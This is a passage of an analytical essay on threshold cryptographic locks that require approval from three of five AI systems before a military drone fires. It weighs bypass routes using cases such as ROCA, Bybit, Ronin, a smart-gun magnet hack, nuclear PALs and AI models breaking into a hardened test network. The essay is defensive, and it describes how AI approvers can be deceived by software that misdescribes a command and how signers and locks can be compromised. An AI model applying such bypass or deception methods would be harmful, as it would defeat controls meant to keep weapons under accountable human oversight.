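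A public list for the drone would likewise let legislators and journalists see a pattern in the appointments. It would also tell a foreign intelligence service whom to bribe or threaten. That risk seems acceptable for the five developers, whose names would probably become known anyway, but the ministry could reasonably keep the names of individual administrators secret.

Publicity alone doesn't stop a replacement. A rule could require four of the five existing signers to approve each change, so that one developer facing removal could not veto it but two together could. The lock can enforce this rule only if it stores the membership list and checks the votes, which requires separate signatures of the kind described earlier. Otherwise, the signers could ignore the rule. Limiting changes to one a year would give people more time to object, but a ministry willing to wait could still replace the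 signers one by one.

### Backup keys

If a fire destroys three of the five hosts and nobody has copies of their key shares, every drone stays locked. Keeping copies of all five shares in a ministry safe would prevent this, but anyone who opened the safe would have the same power as a trusted dealer who kept the key.

The DNS root has a separate group for recovery. Restoring certain master material takes five of seven recovery key share holders, according to BTW Media, while ordinary use takes three of seven officers. The higher number makes sense because recovery should be rare and can wait for people to travel. A backup with a lower quorum than the signing key would also be easier to attack.

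The drone's developers could avoid a central backup if each kept a copy of its share in a second building. If one developer loses both copies, three others can jointly recalculate the missing share without revealing the key. An adversary still needs shares from three developers, but can now steal them from ten places instead of five. The second buildings need protection as good as the first, and organizations may neglect to protect equipment they never expect to use.

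Nuclear forces face the same choice. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, has collected public evidence on permissive action links, locks inside nuclear weapons that prevent arming until someone enters the right code. In a 1987 account quoted on Bellovin's Columbia University page, Donald Cotter, a former Pentagon official, explained that spreading codes too widely could weaken control, while keeping them in too few places might mean that they don't survive an attack. American planners gave survival high priority. For a drone meant to restrain a faction at home, a few weeks without working weapons may be less dangerous than weaker control, so the ministry could install a new key in front of witnesses instead of keeping a backup.

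### One supplier behind five keys

In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that widely used software from the chip maker Infineon produced weak RSA keys, a flaw that became known as ROCA. An RSA public key is the product of two large secret primes, and it is safe only if nobody can work them out. To save time, Infineon's software chose the primes from a restricted set.

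The pattern is easier to see with smaller numbers. A large prime divided by 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7) can leave any of 48 remainders. Infineon's method built each prime to leave the same remainder as some power of 65,537, and those powers leave only 12 different remainders. The product of two such primes also leaves one of those 12, so the pattern also appears in the public key. The real software used the product of at least 39 primes instead of four, which made the pattern unmistakable and ruled out so many candidates that an attacker could find the secret primes.

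The researchers estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about 140 years on a single processor core. Many processors can share the work, so they estimated the cost at $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing. An attacker needed only the public key. The affected chips were in laptops, security tokens and roughly 750,000 Estonian identity cards, whose certificates Estonia suspended that November. Some of the products had passed formal security certification, and the flaw had gone unnoticed for about five years.

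If the drone's five developers had generated their RSA keys in keystores from five brands that all contained Infineon's software, one attacker could have forged all five signatures. This flaw, ROCA, did not affect FROST, BLS or ECDSA keys, but sharing a supplier is still dangerous, particularly if it provides their random number generators.

One developer's good random numbers can make up for the others' poor ones during key generation, but not during signing with FROST, where each signer's one-time values protect its own key share. In the earlier toy example, signer 1 used the one-time value 2 and gave the partial answer 15. Anyone who guessed the 2 could subtract it and divide the remaining 13 by 5 × 4, the challenge times the weight. Modulo 17, the result is 10, signer 1's key share. If three signers used the same predictable random number generator, anyone who saw their partial answers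 could reconstruct the whole key.

The FROST specification makes each one-time value by hashing the key share together with a random number, so a predictable random number generator can't reveal the share on its own. But if the generator repeats an output while the share stays the same, it produces the same one-time value twice, which is enough to reveal the share.

Each developer could also combine random numbers from two unrelated devices, so that the result would be predictable only if both were faulty. ROCA showed that different brands can share a flawed library, so buying from different brands is a weaker safeguard unless the contract requires suppliers to disclose which chips and libraries they use.

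A supplier can also disrupt the system without acting dishonestly, by ending support for its hardware. ICANN created a new DNS root key in 2023 but had to retire it before use because the manufacturer's support for its hardware modules had ended. It then generated a new key on another manufacturer's modules. A fleet whose signers all depend on the same model of module could face such a deadline for every key share at once.

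### Several shares under one account

Five AI systems from five developers may all run in one customer's cloud account. An administrator of that account can often copy disks, replace programs and grant access to keys, so someone who stole the administrator's password could obtain all five key shares. Enclaves would make the shares harder to steal, but the administrator could still switch off all five hosts.

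As with chip makers, no account should hold more than two shares, so the five shares need at least three accounts. These should belong to different organizations with different administrators. If all three accounts trust the same login service, or one contractor maintains them, an intruder could take over all three through a single breach.

Dividing control among several providers protects least against a government. If all the providers operate under one country's law, a court order or emergency decree could compel all of them. Placing some hosts abroad would prevent that, but it would also give foreign governments influence over a national weapon.

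### Who makes the nuclear codes

For its nuclear weapons, the United States divides several of these jobs among separate bodies. The National Security Agency (NSA) generates and distributes all the unlock and launch codes, according to The Week's *Generating the nuclear codes and more*. The agency's annual cybersecurity review (NSA, 2024) confirms that it produces and distributes the keys and codes that secure weapons and nuclear command-and-control systems, but not that these include every unlock code.

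Other units handle the codes afterwards. Park's *The Code to Nuclear Security* describes a "codes flight" at Malmstrom Air Force Base that receives codes from US Strategic Command and loads them into launch centres and missiles. A sergeant in the unit says it also generates codes, so public accounts don't settle exactly who creates which codes. The Twentieth Air Force, which runs the missile bases, requires more than one person to control coded equipment.

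A Department of Defense directive also bars people with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that can reach a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how someone might defeat a weapon's controls. For the drone, the equivalent would be a rule that nobody who writes the lock's firmware may also install keys.

Unlike the makers of nuclear codes, the people who install a public key never handle a secret that could fire the weapon. They can still install the wrong key, so it would help to give that job to an agency that has no drones and plays no part in choosing the signers.

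Park reports that a second launch centre must also confirm a missile launch, and that other crews on duty can send a code to inhibit it. But the same unit, the codes flight, prepares both the launch codes and the inhibit codes.

These divisions make it hard for a rogue crew or code clerk to launch a missile. They are not meant to restrain the president, who alone can authorize a launch and to whom all these bodies answer. If the drone's lock is supposed to restrain a faction with lawful command, spreading the six jobs across departments it commands will not be enough. People the faction cannot dismiss would have to hold some of those jobs, starting with the power to veto new keys and firmware.

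## Ways round a threshold lock

Someone with enough time, skill and access can get round any lock. The drone's lock is worth having if it makes a bypass difficult and likely to be noticed before the munition falls. A bypass means making the release mechanism work without three genuine approvals of that particular command. If an AI system approves one order and its host signs another, the approval isn't genuine, even though the signature is valid.

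| Route | What the attacker needs | How far it reaches | Who might notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over three signers | a way into three hosts, or into something they share | every drone with the same root public key | whoever watches the hosts |
| Have honest signers approve a misdescribed command | control of the software that describes commands to them | the drones that the false command names | anyone who reads the exact message before signing |
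| Alter the lock | hands on the drone, or control of its keys or firmware | one drone, or the fleet through an update | inspectors |
| Drive the mechanism directly | hands on the drone | one drone | the ground crew |
| Use weapons without a lock | authority over other units | whatever those units have | the people in those units |

A foreign intruder would probably prefer the first two routes, which need no physical access. A faction with lawful command already has mechanics, hangars and other units, so the last three may require very little extra effort.

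### Three days against a grid controller

In spring 2017, a team of expert hackers from Sandia National Laboratories attacked two power-grid control systems at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (Babay, Schultz and colleagues, 2019, *Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid*). One was a commercial product set up according to NIST's recommendations. The other was Spire, the Johns Hopkins software whose replicas sign commands jointly.

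Each system operated a controller, a small industrial computer that opens and closes circuit breakers. Spire's controller managed seven simulated breakers that fed four buildings, and a program flipped them in a fixed cycle to give the attackers something to disrupt. The defenders could watch but not intervene.

The Sandia team started in the simulated company's office network, which a firewall separated from the control systems. Within a few hours, they reached the commercial system, copied its controller's memory and loaded their own settings, which gave them control of it. When they later got direct access to the control network, they also fed false readings to the operators' screen.

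From the same starting point, they could not see Spire. After a couple of hours they asked to be put on its control network, and then spent two days trying to intercept, impersonate and flood its traffic, without success.

On the third day the team received an ordinary user account on one of Spire's four replicas, along with the source code. They shut down that replica's communications, but the other three carried on. They ran a modified program to exploit a flaw in the latest public version of Spire's network software, but newly added encryption cut the program off from the other replicas. A second modified program joined the network, but its attack targeted code that Spire's secure mode leaves switched off. Two well-known ways of gaining full control of the machine failed because its operating system was up to date. Finally, the team received full control of the replica and the latest source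 code, but still could not disrupt the system.

SERDP-ESTCP, the US Defense Department programme that sponsored the project, also reports that the attackers compromised nothing that Spire protected and that the replicas ignored illegal commands. Neither account is independent, since one comes from the developers and the other from the sponsor.

This is a strong result for the whole system but a weak test of joint signing, because the developers had configured Spire to survive the loss of one replica and the attackers never controlled two. Babay and colleagues also give much of the credit to how they set up the network. They had encrypted all traffic, put the replicas on a separate network and fixed in advance which machine could use which address and socket. They think that without these steps the attackers would probably have at least stopped the system from working. The commercial system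 doesn't seem to have had the same preparation, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from replication and how much from careful configuration.

Babay and colleagues accept that the attackers might have succeeded with more time. The Sandia team also worked from another site, which made the exercise realistic as a remote attack but may have limited the attacks they tried.

The last links to Spire's controller and the substation's breaker were plain cables carrying unprotected messages, but remote attackers could not reach those cables. The drone has a similar wire between its lock and its release mechanism, and any mechanic can reach it.

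Operators tend to find ways round a slow safeguard, but Spire's protection did not slow it down. In a 2018 trial at a disused power plant in Honolulu, Spire displayed a change in the grid within 400 to 500 milliseconds, about half the time the plant's commercial system took, according to Power Magazine's *Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA Demonstrated at Power Plant*.

### Valid signatures on the wrong transaction

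Around 21 February 2025, thieves took roughly $1.5 billion in digital assets from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit's own staff signed the transaction, so the thieves did not need to steal any signing keys.

Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required approval from at least three people, who gave it through a web page run by a supplier called Safe. The attackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and changed the page's code. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, found that the altered page worked normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved what looked like a routine transfer, the page passed a different transaction to the signing device and then put the original details back. The signed transaction gave the attackers control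 of the wallet. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that the intruders had worked during the developer's normal hours and stayed unnoticed until the theft.

The rule requiring three signatures worked as designed. Bybit (2025) says outside investigators found no sign of a break-in on its systems, and the Safe Ecosystem Foundation says they found no flaw in the wallet's contracts, the programs that enforce its rules. Both organizations had reputations to protect, but their statements fit the analysis by Rivas and colleagues at the security company NCC Group.

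The signers had one chance to catch the fraud. An expert interviewed in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says they approved the transaction without checking its full details on the hardware device that held the key. But Rivas and colleagues show that such a device would have displayed long strings of code in which the real and false transactions looked much alike, though the researchers could only infer what the signers saw.

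AI systems also depend on software to show them what they are approving, because a program has to turn the drone command's 31 bytes into words that a model can read. If that program describes a firing range when the bytes specify a town, the model may unknowingly approve a strike on the town. If the ministry supplies the same program to all five developers, changing it once could deceive all five systems. Each developer should therefore write its own program and run it on the exact bytes that its host will sign. This would be fairly easy, because a drone command has only five fixed fields, whereas Bybit's wallet accepted instructions to run almost any program.

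That flexibility made the theft much worse, because the same three approvals that could move money could also replace the code that controlled the wallet. Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler wallet, limited to the transfers Bybit needed, might have prevented the theft. This is another reason to keep the drone's firmware key separate from its release key.

They also suggest an internal service that compares each transaction with fixed rules. The drone's lock already does some of this by checking the area and time, but it could also refuse any area on a permanent list, such as the capital. Changing the list would require the firmware key, so a faction that had deceived three AI systems would still have to deceive the developers' staff.

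### Nine keys and one forgotten permission

Ronin, a blockchain used by players of the game Axie Infinity, lost 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, on 23 March 2022. Its bridge, which moves assets to and from the Ethereum blockchain, paid out when five of its nine validator computers signed a withdrawal. Sky Mavis, the company behind Ronin, ran four of the nine.

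Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that the attackers deceived one Sky Mavis employee and used their access to reach the company's four validators. The attackers needed a fifth signature. Axie DAO, a separate organization, ran another validator, and in November 2021 it had allowed Sky Mavis to sign some transactions on its behalf because the network was overloaded. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody cancelled the permission, and three months later the attackers used it to get the fifth signature.

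On paper, an attacker had to compromise five of nine signers. In practice, breaking into one company was enough.

The 2022 theft from the Ronin bridge went unnoticed for six days, until a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. People would notice a drone strike at once, but they might not notice the theft of the key shares that made it possible. This is another reason to refresh the shares regularly.

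Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) blames the small number of validators and announces that the threshold will rise to eight of nine. This explanation seems incomplete, because it also mattered who ran the validators. Nine run by separate, unconnected organizations would have been much harder to compromise, and even a hundred run by Sky Mavis could have been compromised together. A threshold of eight would have stopped these attackers, who had only five signatures, but it would also have let any two broken validators halt every withdrawal. Ronin had chosen five because some validators kept falling behind. An armed force whose AI hosts often fail to respond will be tempted to lower its quorum for the same reason.

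Forgotten permissions are an equally likely problem for the drone. A developer whose engineers are unavailable during an exercise might let the ministry's contractor operate its host for a week, and the contractor's login might still work a year later. Auditors should record everyone who can sign with each share, as well as its official holder. They should repeat the check after every emergency, because people are most likely to grant temporary access during one.

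### One route to every signer

Suppose each of the five signers has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised during a year, independently of the others. There are ten possible groups of three, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 per cent. Adding the chances of four and five brings the chance of at least three to 0.86 per cent, about a twelfth of the risk with a single signer.

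If there is also a 2 per cent chance of an event that compromises all five together, such as a break-in at a login service they share, the total becomes 2 per cent plus 0.86 per cent of the remaining 98 per cent, or 2.8 per cent. More than two-thirds of the risk then comes from such an event. The table compares three ways of reducing the risk.

| Arrangement | Chance that an attacker can forge a command |
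|---|---|
| Three of five, no common route | 0.86% |
| Three of five, with a 2% common route | 2.8% |
| The same, but each signer's own risk falls to 5% | 2.1% |
| The same, but four of five must sign | 2.0% |
| The same, but the common route falls to 1% | 1.8% |

In this example, halving the risk from the shared login service improves security more than halving the risk at all five developers, and it would probably be cheaper. The probabilities are invented, but halving the shared risk always helps more if that risk is over twice the chance that three or more signers are compromised independently.

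Shared custody has a similar effect. The earlier limit of two shares per cloud account allows three accounts to hold the five shares, split two, two and one, so any two accounts have enough shares to sign. If each account has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance of a forged command is 2.8 per cent even without a common route. Using five separate accounts would bring it back to 0.86 per cent. If one account held three shares, the chance would be 10 per cent, the same as with a single signer. Ronin was close to that arrangement.

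### What AI intruders cost

The chance of compromising any one signer may rise quickly as AI systems improve at hacking. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, reports tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

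The UK's AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a test network, and OpenAI's models solved it on its first use, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts the fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50.

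At the median price, breaking into three such networks would cost about $500, and an attacker could work on all three at once. This is only a rough guide to the cost of attacking the drone's hosts. Zero Energy had automatic protection software but no human defenders, AISI had turned off some Windows protections, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Administrator access to a company's network also would not automatically let an intruder use a key share inside a keystore or an enclave, although both have weaknesses.

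Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. They also don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But AISI calls its findings a minimum, and better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could produce stronger results.

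AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, so ordinary customers would not get the same help. This protection may be temporary, because anyone can download and modify open-weight models. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

AI models were already getting better at hacking rapidly before Zero Energy. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task that models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above that trend. The estimate is uncertain, partly because only six of the test's tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more.

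A quorum gives less protection as each signer becomes easier to compromise. If the risk of compromise for each of five signers rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the chance that at least three are compromised rises about nineteenfold, from 0.86 to 16 per cent. The quorum reduces a 10 per cent risk nearly twelvefold but a 30 per cent risk by less than half. At 50 per cent it makes no difference, and above that it is easier to compromise than a single signer. AI intruders could also raise the risk for all five signers at once, since a model that finds a software flaw on one host can try it on the other four within minutes.

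Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws first. Restarting the hosts often from clean software would also help, as it does in the substation. If an intruder started just after a daily restart, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run would finish before the next one, but restarting every four hours would interrupt even the fastest run. An intruder who had already found a way in could probably repeat it much faster, so each restart would also have to vary the code. Fixing vulnerabilities within hours, as the NCSC advises, is just as important.

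Easier hacking also makes deception easier. The Bybit theft, for example, began with the hacking of one developer's computer. Easier hacking makes much less difference to an attacker who has physical access to the weapon.

### A handgun and some magnets

The German company Armatix began selling a handgun in 2014 that was meant to fire only near a special watch worn by its owner. At the Def Con hacking conference in July 2017, a hacker known as Plore showed how to defeat the lock. BBC News' *Smart gun hacked with cheap magnet* reports that a cheap magnet was enough. IBTimes UK lists Plore's equipment as cheap magnets and a $20 radio device, and says Plore could also jam the gun at will.

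The magnet must have acted on the gun's physical parts, since it could not have supplied a code or imitated the watch's radio signal. Stronger encryption between the watch and the gun would therefore not have helped.

This was one early product, and later guns may be better. Biofire sells one that recognizes its owner's face and fingerprint. In WHYY's *The first smart gun with facial and fingerprint recognition*, the gun stayed locked when an unauthorized reporter picked it up. But the demonstration was at the company's own firing range and the reporter wasn't trying to defeat the lock, so it is evidence of normal operation but little evidence of resistance to attack.

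The drone's designers could put the switch inside the release mechanism and make the mechanism unusable if anyone opened it, an approach with precedents in nuclear weapons. This would raise the price of every drone and make repairs harder. It would also need testing by people with tools, time and a drone they could destroy. The attackers in the 2017 Spire exercise never touched the equipment, so its results don't show whether this approach would work.

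Unlike a software attack, a physical bypass has to be repeated on every weapon. If a mechanic needs two hours to rewire a drone, a fleet of a thousand would take 2,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for fifty mechanics. A faction could describe the work as routine maintenance, but some of the fifty might realize what they were doing and refuse or warn somebody. The lock would then restore some of the dependence on human cooperation that Forethought fears automation will remove. This protection disappears if robots do the maintenance, and it does little to stop an assassin, who may need only one weapon.

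### Weapons that have no lock

A faction could also use weapons that have no locks instead of the locked drones. An armed force would take years to fit locks to everything it owns, and some of its older weapons might never get them. Phil Neray, a security executive quoted by Power Magazine, saw the same problem for Spire, because power networks still contain insecure equipment more than ten years old.

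If 800 of a thousand drones had locks, the faction could still fire the other 200 on its orders alone. That could be enough for a coup if nobody intervened. The locks might even make intervention harder, because loyal commanders would need three signatures before their own drones could fire. The faction could disarm the 800 locked drones by cutting their links to the AI hosts, and its 200 would still work.

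The order in which weapons receive locks therefore matters. Locks should go first to forces near the capital and any others that could seize the government before the rest of the military reacted. Locking the loyal units first would make the country easier to capture.

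## Cryptographic locks compared with procedural rules

The defence ministry could do without a lock and issue a regulation instead, under which no drone may release its munition until three of the five AI systems approve. A regulation needs no key shares, witnesses or extra wiring. Since a faction may be able to rewire the drones or use others that have no lock, the lock has to offer something that the regulation cannot. The case for it rests on four premises:

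1. A procedure binds only people or software that the commander cannot replace or persuade.
2. A lock keeps its condition until someone alters it.
3. Altering many devices takes time, and other people can notice.
4. That time lets other institutions act.

If all four are true, a faction that wants to fire without approval has to start early and risk discovery, whereas under a regulation it only has to give an order. The argument holds even if the lock can be broken, as long as breaking it is slow and conspicuous. Nuclear weapons are the best test of this argument because governments have guarded them with both rules and coded locks since the 1960s, and some of those safeguards were in place during a coup and the collapse of a state.

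### Whoever carries out the rule

A regulation restrains a commander only if the people or machines that carry it out comply. If a program on the drone counts the approvals, the commander can order a new version that skips the count, and that version may be installed on a thousand drones overnight. Human crews take longer to replace, and some will argue or refuse. Procedural rules therefore restrain a commander of automated forces much less than a commander of human ones.

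People have sometimes resisted great pressure. In April 1961, rebel generals seized Algiers and wanted control of a French nuclear device that was ready for testing in the Sahara. General Jean Thiry, who commanded the test site, refused to obey them, as Bruno Tertrais recounts in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013). But the rebels had no lawful authority over Thiry, and a faction with lawful command could have replaced him beforehand.

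Rules also weaken when nobody is attacking them. A two-person rule required crews of America's land-based Minuteman nuclear missiles to work in qualified pairs and watch each other whenever they were near the weapons or their controls. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, says crews had always slept on duty in breach of this rule and that the Air Force knowingly let them. An older safeguard required two people to turn keys several metres apart within a few seconds. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, says he has read that every launch officer worked out how to do this alone with a spoon and a piece of string. This second-hand claim fits Blair's account of how crews treated rules.

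A cryptographic lock still depends on the people who guard its codes, and they can get tired. In certain conditions, US Air Force safety rules require two people to continuously guard a missile site that contains launch codes or parts of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that three members of a Minuteman crew in North Dakota fell asleep in a rest area while they had launch code devices with them. The drone's lock avoids part of this problem because it contains no secret, but the five developers must still guard their key shares.

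### From a sentry to a coded lock

According to Tertrais, a congressional committee found in 1960 that a single 18-year-old sentry with a carbine was all that protected American nuclear weapons in Europe against theft or unauthorized use. Only the president could lawfully authorize their use, but some were meant for aircraft that allied pilots would fly. The sentry was supposed to keep the weapons in American custody by stopping anyone who tried to take off without permission.

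In June 1962, President Kennedy replaced this arrangement with *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (The White House, 1962). It committed the government to fit permissive action links (PALs) to all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. PALs are locks that keep a weapon from arming without the right code. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him a list of four possible aims, in rising order of technical difficulty.

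| Aim | Wiesner's assessment in 1962 |
|---|---|
| Stop a mentally ill individual | partly achieved already, and the locks would probably be decisive |
| Meet the legal and political requirements for American control | outside his review |
| Stop American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or battle | the locks would deter it |
| Keep weapons unusable after an organized group or foreign power seized them | not fully possible without a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to get round the lock |

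Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. If the American officer guarding the weapon held it, the weapon would be as ready to fire as it was without the lock. The lock therefore mainly moved the decision from people beside the weapon, whom an attacker could shoot or persuade, to people somewhere else. The drone's lock would move the decision to five companies, and the lock's value depends on how much harder those companies are to coerce than the drone's crew.

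Military officers strongly opposed PALs at first, according to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004). They resented the suggestion that the government couldn't trust them and feared that the locks would make weapons less reliable. They later accepted the locks because a locked weapon could be placed nearer the front line without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use it.

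Wiesner's office had an estimate of $23.4 million for the work and expected it to finish in August 1964. In March 1963 the government gave the programme the highest national priority (US National Security Council, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*, 1963). But Bellovin found that some American nuclear weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974, and that half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981.

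### How the locks resist bypass, as far as anyone outside knows

Recent PAL codes have six or twelve digits. They are much shorter than the numbers in a signature scheme, but they are long enough because the lock permanently disables the weapon after too many wrong guesses. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so if the lock allowed ten guesses, a thief would have one chance in 100,000. With twelve digits, the chance would be one in 100 billion.

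The drone's lock needs far larger numbers because anyone who reads the public key out of a captured drone can test guesses at the private key on as many other computers as they have, with no counter to limit the attempts.

Stopping people from bypassing a lock was a harder problem for weapon designers than stopping them from guessing its code. Bellovin concludes that a designer should find the one path that every use of the weapon must take and block it. For a nuclear weapon, he thinks this is probably the electrical supply to the detonators. A tamper-resistant skin protects the sensitive parts, and some early locks carried false markings to mislead anyone without the manual. Skilled people could still bypass those early models with difficulty, but apparently not the newest, known as Category F.

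No independent group has published an attempt to break a permissive action link (PAL). After years of studying technical reports and filing freedom-of-information requests, Bellovin wrote that he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work. He found no sign that deployed PALs use public-key cryptography, although engineers built a prototype that did in the late 1980s. Much of the confidence in the best locks therefore rests on statements by people who had access to secret designs or were responsible for them. A public design for the drone's lock would let outsiders look for flaws, which seems preferable when the lock is meant to restrain the government that owns it.

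### Eight zeros

A lock enforces whatever condition people set, even a useless one. Bruce Blair claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had set the unlock code for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. Ten years later, the military told Congress that no such code had ever "been used to enable" the missiles, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

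Blair answered by citing the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the code switches on the unlocking panel were normally set to 00000000. Under its launch checklist, a crew member turned one switch to unlock the missiles and did not enter a code. By March 1978 the checklist included a step for entering a code, because the Air Force had installed new panels in 1977 and the crew now had to wait for a code that came with the launch order. Blair also quotes an official history from 1977, according to which removing the code from the launch centres would end their "independent launch capability".

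Blair's argument is stronger. If the history he quotes is accurate, crews before 1977 already had everything they needed to unlock their missiles. Whether eight zeros counted as a code is then mostly a matter of definition, since a number that every crew member knows can't stop any of them from unlocking the missiles. His evidence is less complete for his claim that the zeros stayed in place during a launch. The manual describes them as the setting "under normal conditions", so that claim relies on crew members' memories and on the fact that the checklist gives no other instruction.

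His accusation that the Air Force violated the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 order has less support. That order covered weapons in NATO commands, and the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that officials had postponed any decision about Minuteman until they had studied a feasibility report.

Bellovin (2004) points out in *The secret code is 00000000* that the Minuteman code was also not a PAL. A PAL sits inside the nuclear weapon's tamper-resistant barrier. The Minuteman panel was a use control system, which governs the missile that carries the weapon, so a thief who took the warhead off the missile would leave that system behind. The drone's lock has the same limitation. It controls the release mechanism, so it can't stop someone who unbolts the munition and sets it off by other means.

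The remedy for the all-zero code was to change who had the code, but accounts differ on what prompted it. Bellovin credits Blair's warning to Congress. Blair himself writes that the Air Force wanted fewer crews and planned to let one member sleep on duty, so it needed a technical safeguard to make up for the relaxed two-person rule. Both may have played a part.

On a drone, the equivalent of the zeros would be a lock that left the factory with a test key whose private half is printed in the maintenance manual. The lock would accept any command a mechanic signed with that key until someone checked. But an inspector can find a bad key by reading it out once, if the firmware reports it correctly, whereas checking that crews obey a rule requires watching them on every shift. A lock preserves mistakes as well as good settings, and the main advantage of this permanence is that the mistakes last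 long enough for someone to find them.

### How long Ukraine would have needed

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, Ukraine had thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory, but Moscow controlled the codes. This is the closest there has been to a test of how long coded controls can delay an owner who has the weapons, skilled engineers and no fear of arrest. Several people estimated how long Ukraine would need to bypass the controls.

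| Estimate | What Ukraine would achieve | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 months | break the launch codes | senior Russian officers, according to Time |
| 9 months | take operational control | experts in Russia's missile forces, according to Sokov |
| 12 to 18 months | break the codes and gain complete operational control | unnamed Western analysts, according to Euromaidan Press |

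Nobody tested these figures. The officers who spoke to Time had a reason to make Ukraine look dangerous, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) argues that the weapons were more useful to Ukraine than people usually think. The estimates also cover work beyond the codes. In his chapter on Soviet weapons in Sokolski and Tertrais' book, Nikolai Sokov explains that the long-range missiles pointed at the United States and could not hit anything in Russia closer than the Urals. To deter Russia, Ukraine would have had to retarget them as well. But Ukraine had advantages that few other countries would have had, including an institute in Kharkiv that had specialized in missile guidance and control systems.

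Russia noticed what Ukraine was doing, and was well placed to do so because its engineers already worked on the missiles. The Russian officers told Time that Ukraine was doing everything it could to break the codes, and Ukraine had stopped letting Russian engineers carry out routine maintenance. A faction that altered drones in its own hangars would have fewer foreigners around to notice.

The effect of the delay is harder to judge. Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by 1994 and the last warheads left by 1996, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. Even by the longest estimate, counted from December 1991, the delay would have ended in mid-1993, so the codes cannot have been the only obstacle. Sokov reports that a Ukrainian military study advised against becoming a nuclear power because the country would also have had to produce and maintain warheads. According to Euromaidan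 Press, the United States threatened Ukraine with isolation and Russia threatened to cut off its oil and gas. The codes probably helped by slowing the nuclear option while the United States and Russia applied this pressure. There are few cases to compare. *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) counts only four countries that have ever given up nuclear weapons on their territory.

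A drone's lock would delay a faction much less. Altering many devices takes time, but the delay depends on how many weapons the faction needs, which may be few. In the earlier example, fifty mechanics needed a working week to rewire the whole fleet. A coup may need only a hundred drones, which the same mechanics could rewire in four hours.

Designers can help by making each alteration slower. If tampering ruined the release mechanism and replacing it took 80 hours of work, altering a hundred drones would keep fifty mechanics busy for four weeks. Legitimate work on nuclear missiles is already slow and visible. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that changing Minuteman launch codes means opening the launch sites, takes up to 20 hours and brings extra guards to places that are normally deserted. But an illegitimate change might look the same from outside the fence, so observers also need to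 know which work is authorized.

### Three days in August 1991

On 18 August 1991, plotters isolated the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, at his holiday house in Crimea. A team of officers nearby had his "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal for authorizing the use of nuclear weapons. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who also had briefcases, supported the coup.

At 16:32 the officers' lines to Moscow went dead. The plotters could cut them without breaking any codes because the security service, the KGB, controlled the president's telephones as well as his guards. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) includes translated testimony from Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded the division responsible for the president's link to the nuclear forces. Boldyrev's staff told him that evening that the cause was unknown and the next morning that a rockslide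 had damaged the cable. He learned of the coup from the radio before he went to work, some 15 hours after the lines failed. By that evening the team was flying back to Moscow with the terminal, its memory erased. Sokov calculates that Gorbachev was without control for about 73 hours.

Having time to respond does not help other institutions if the warning looks like a technical fault. The drone's hosts should therefore report any unexplained loss of contact to a court or legislature as well as to the ministry's engineers, since the ministry may have caused the loss.

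The accounts of what happened to the other two briefcases are impossible to reconcile.

| Account | Source |
|---|---|
| Both became fully functional once the president's was out of contact | Sokov |
| Operators in Moscow deactivated both | Tsypkin |
| The chief of the General Staff changed the codes, making all three useless | the chief himself, according to The Moscow Times |
| The whole system stopped working without the president's terminal | Boldyrev's testimony |

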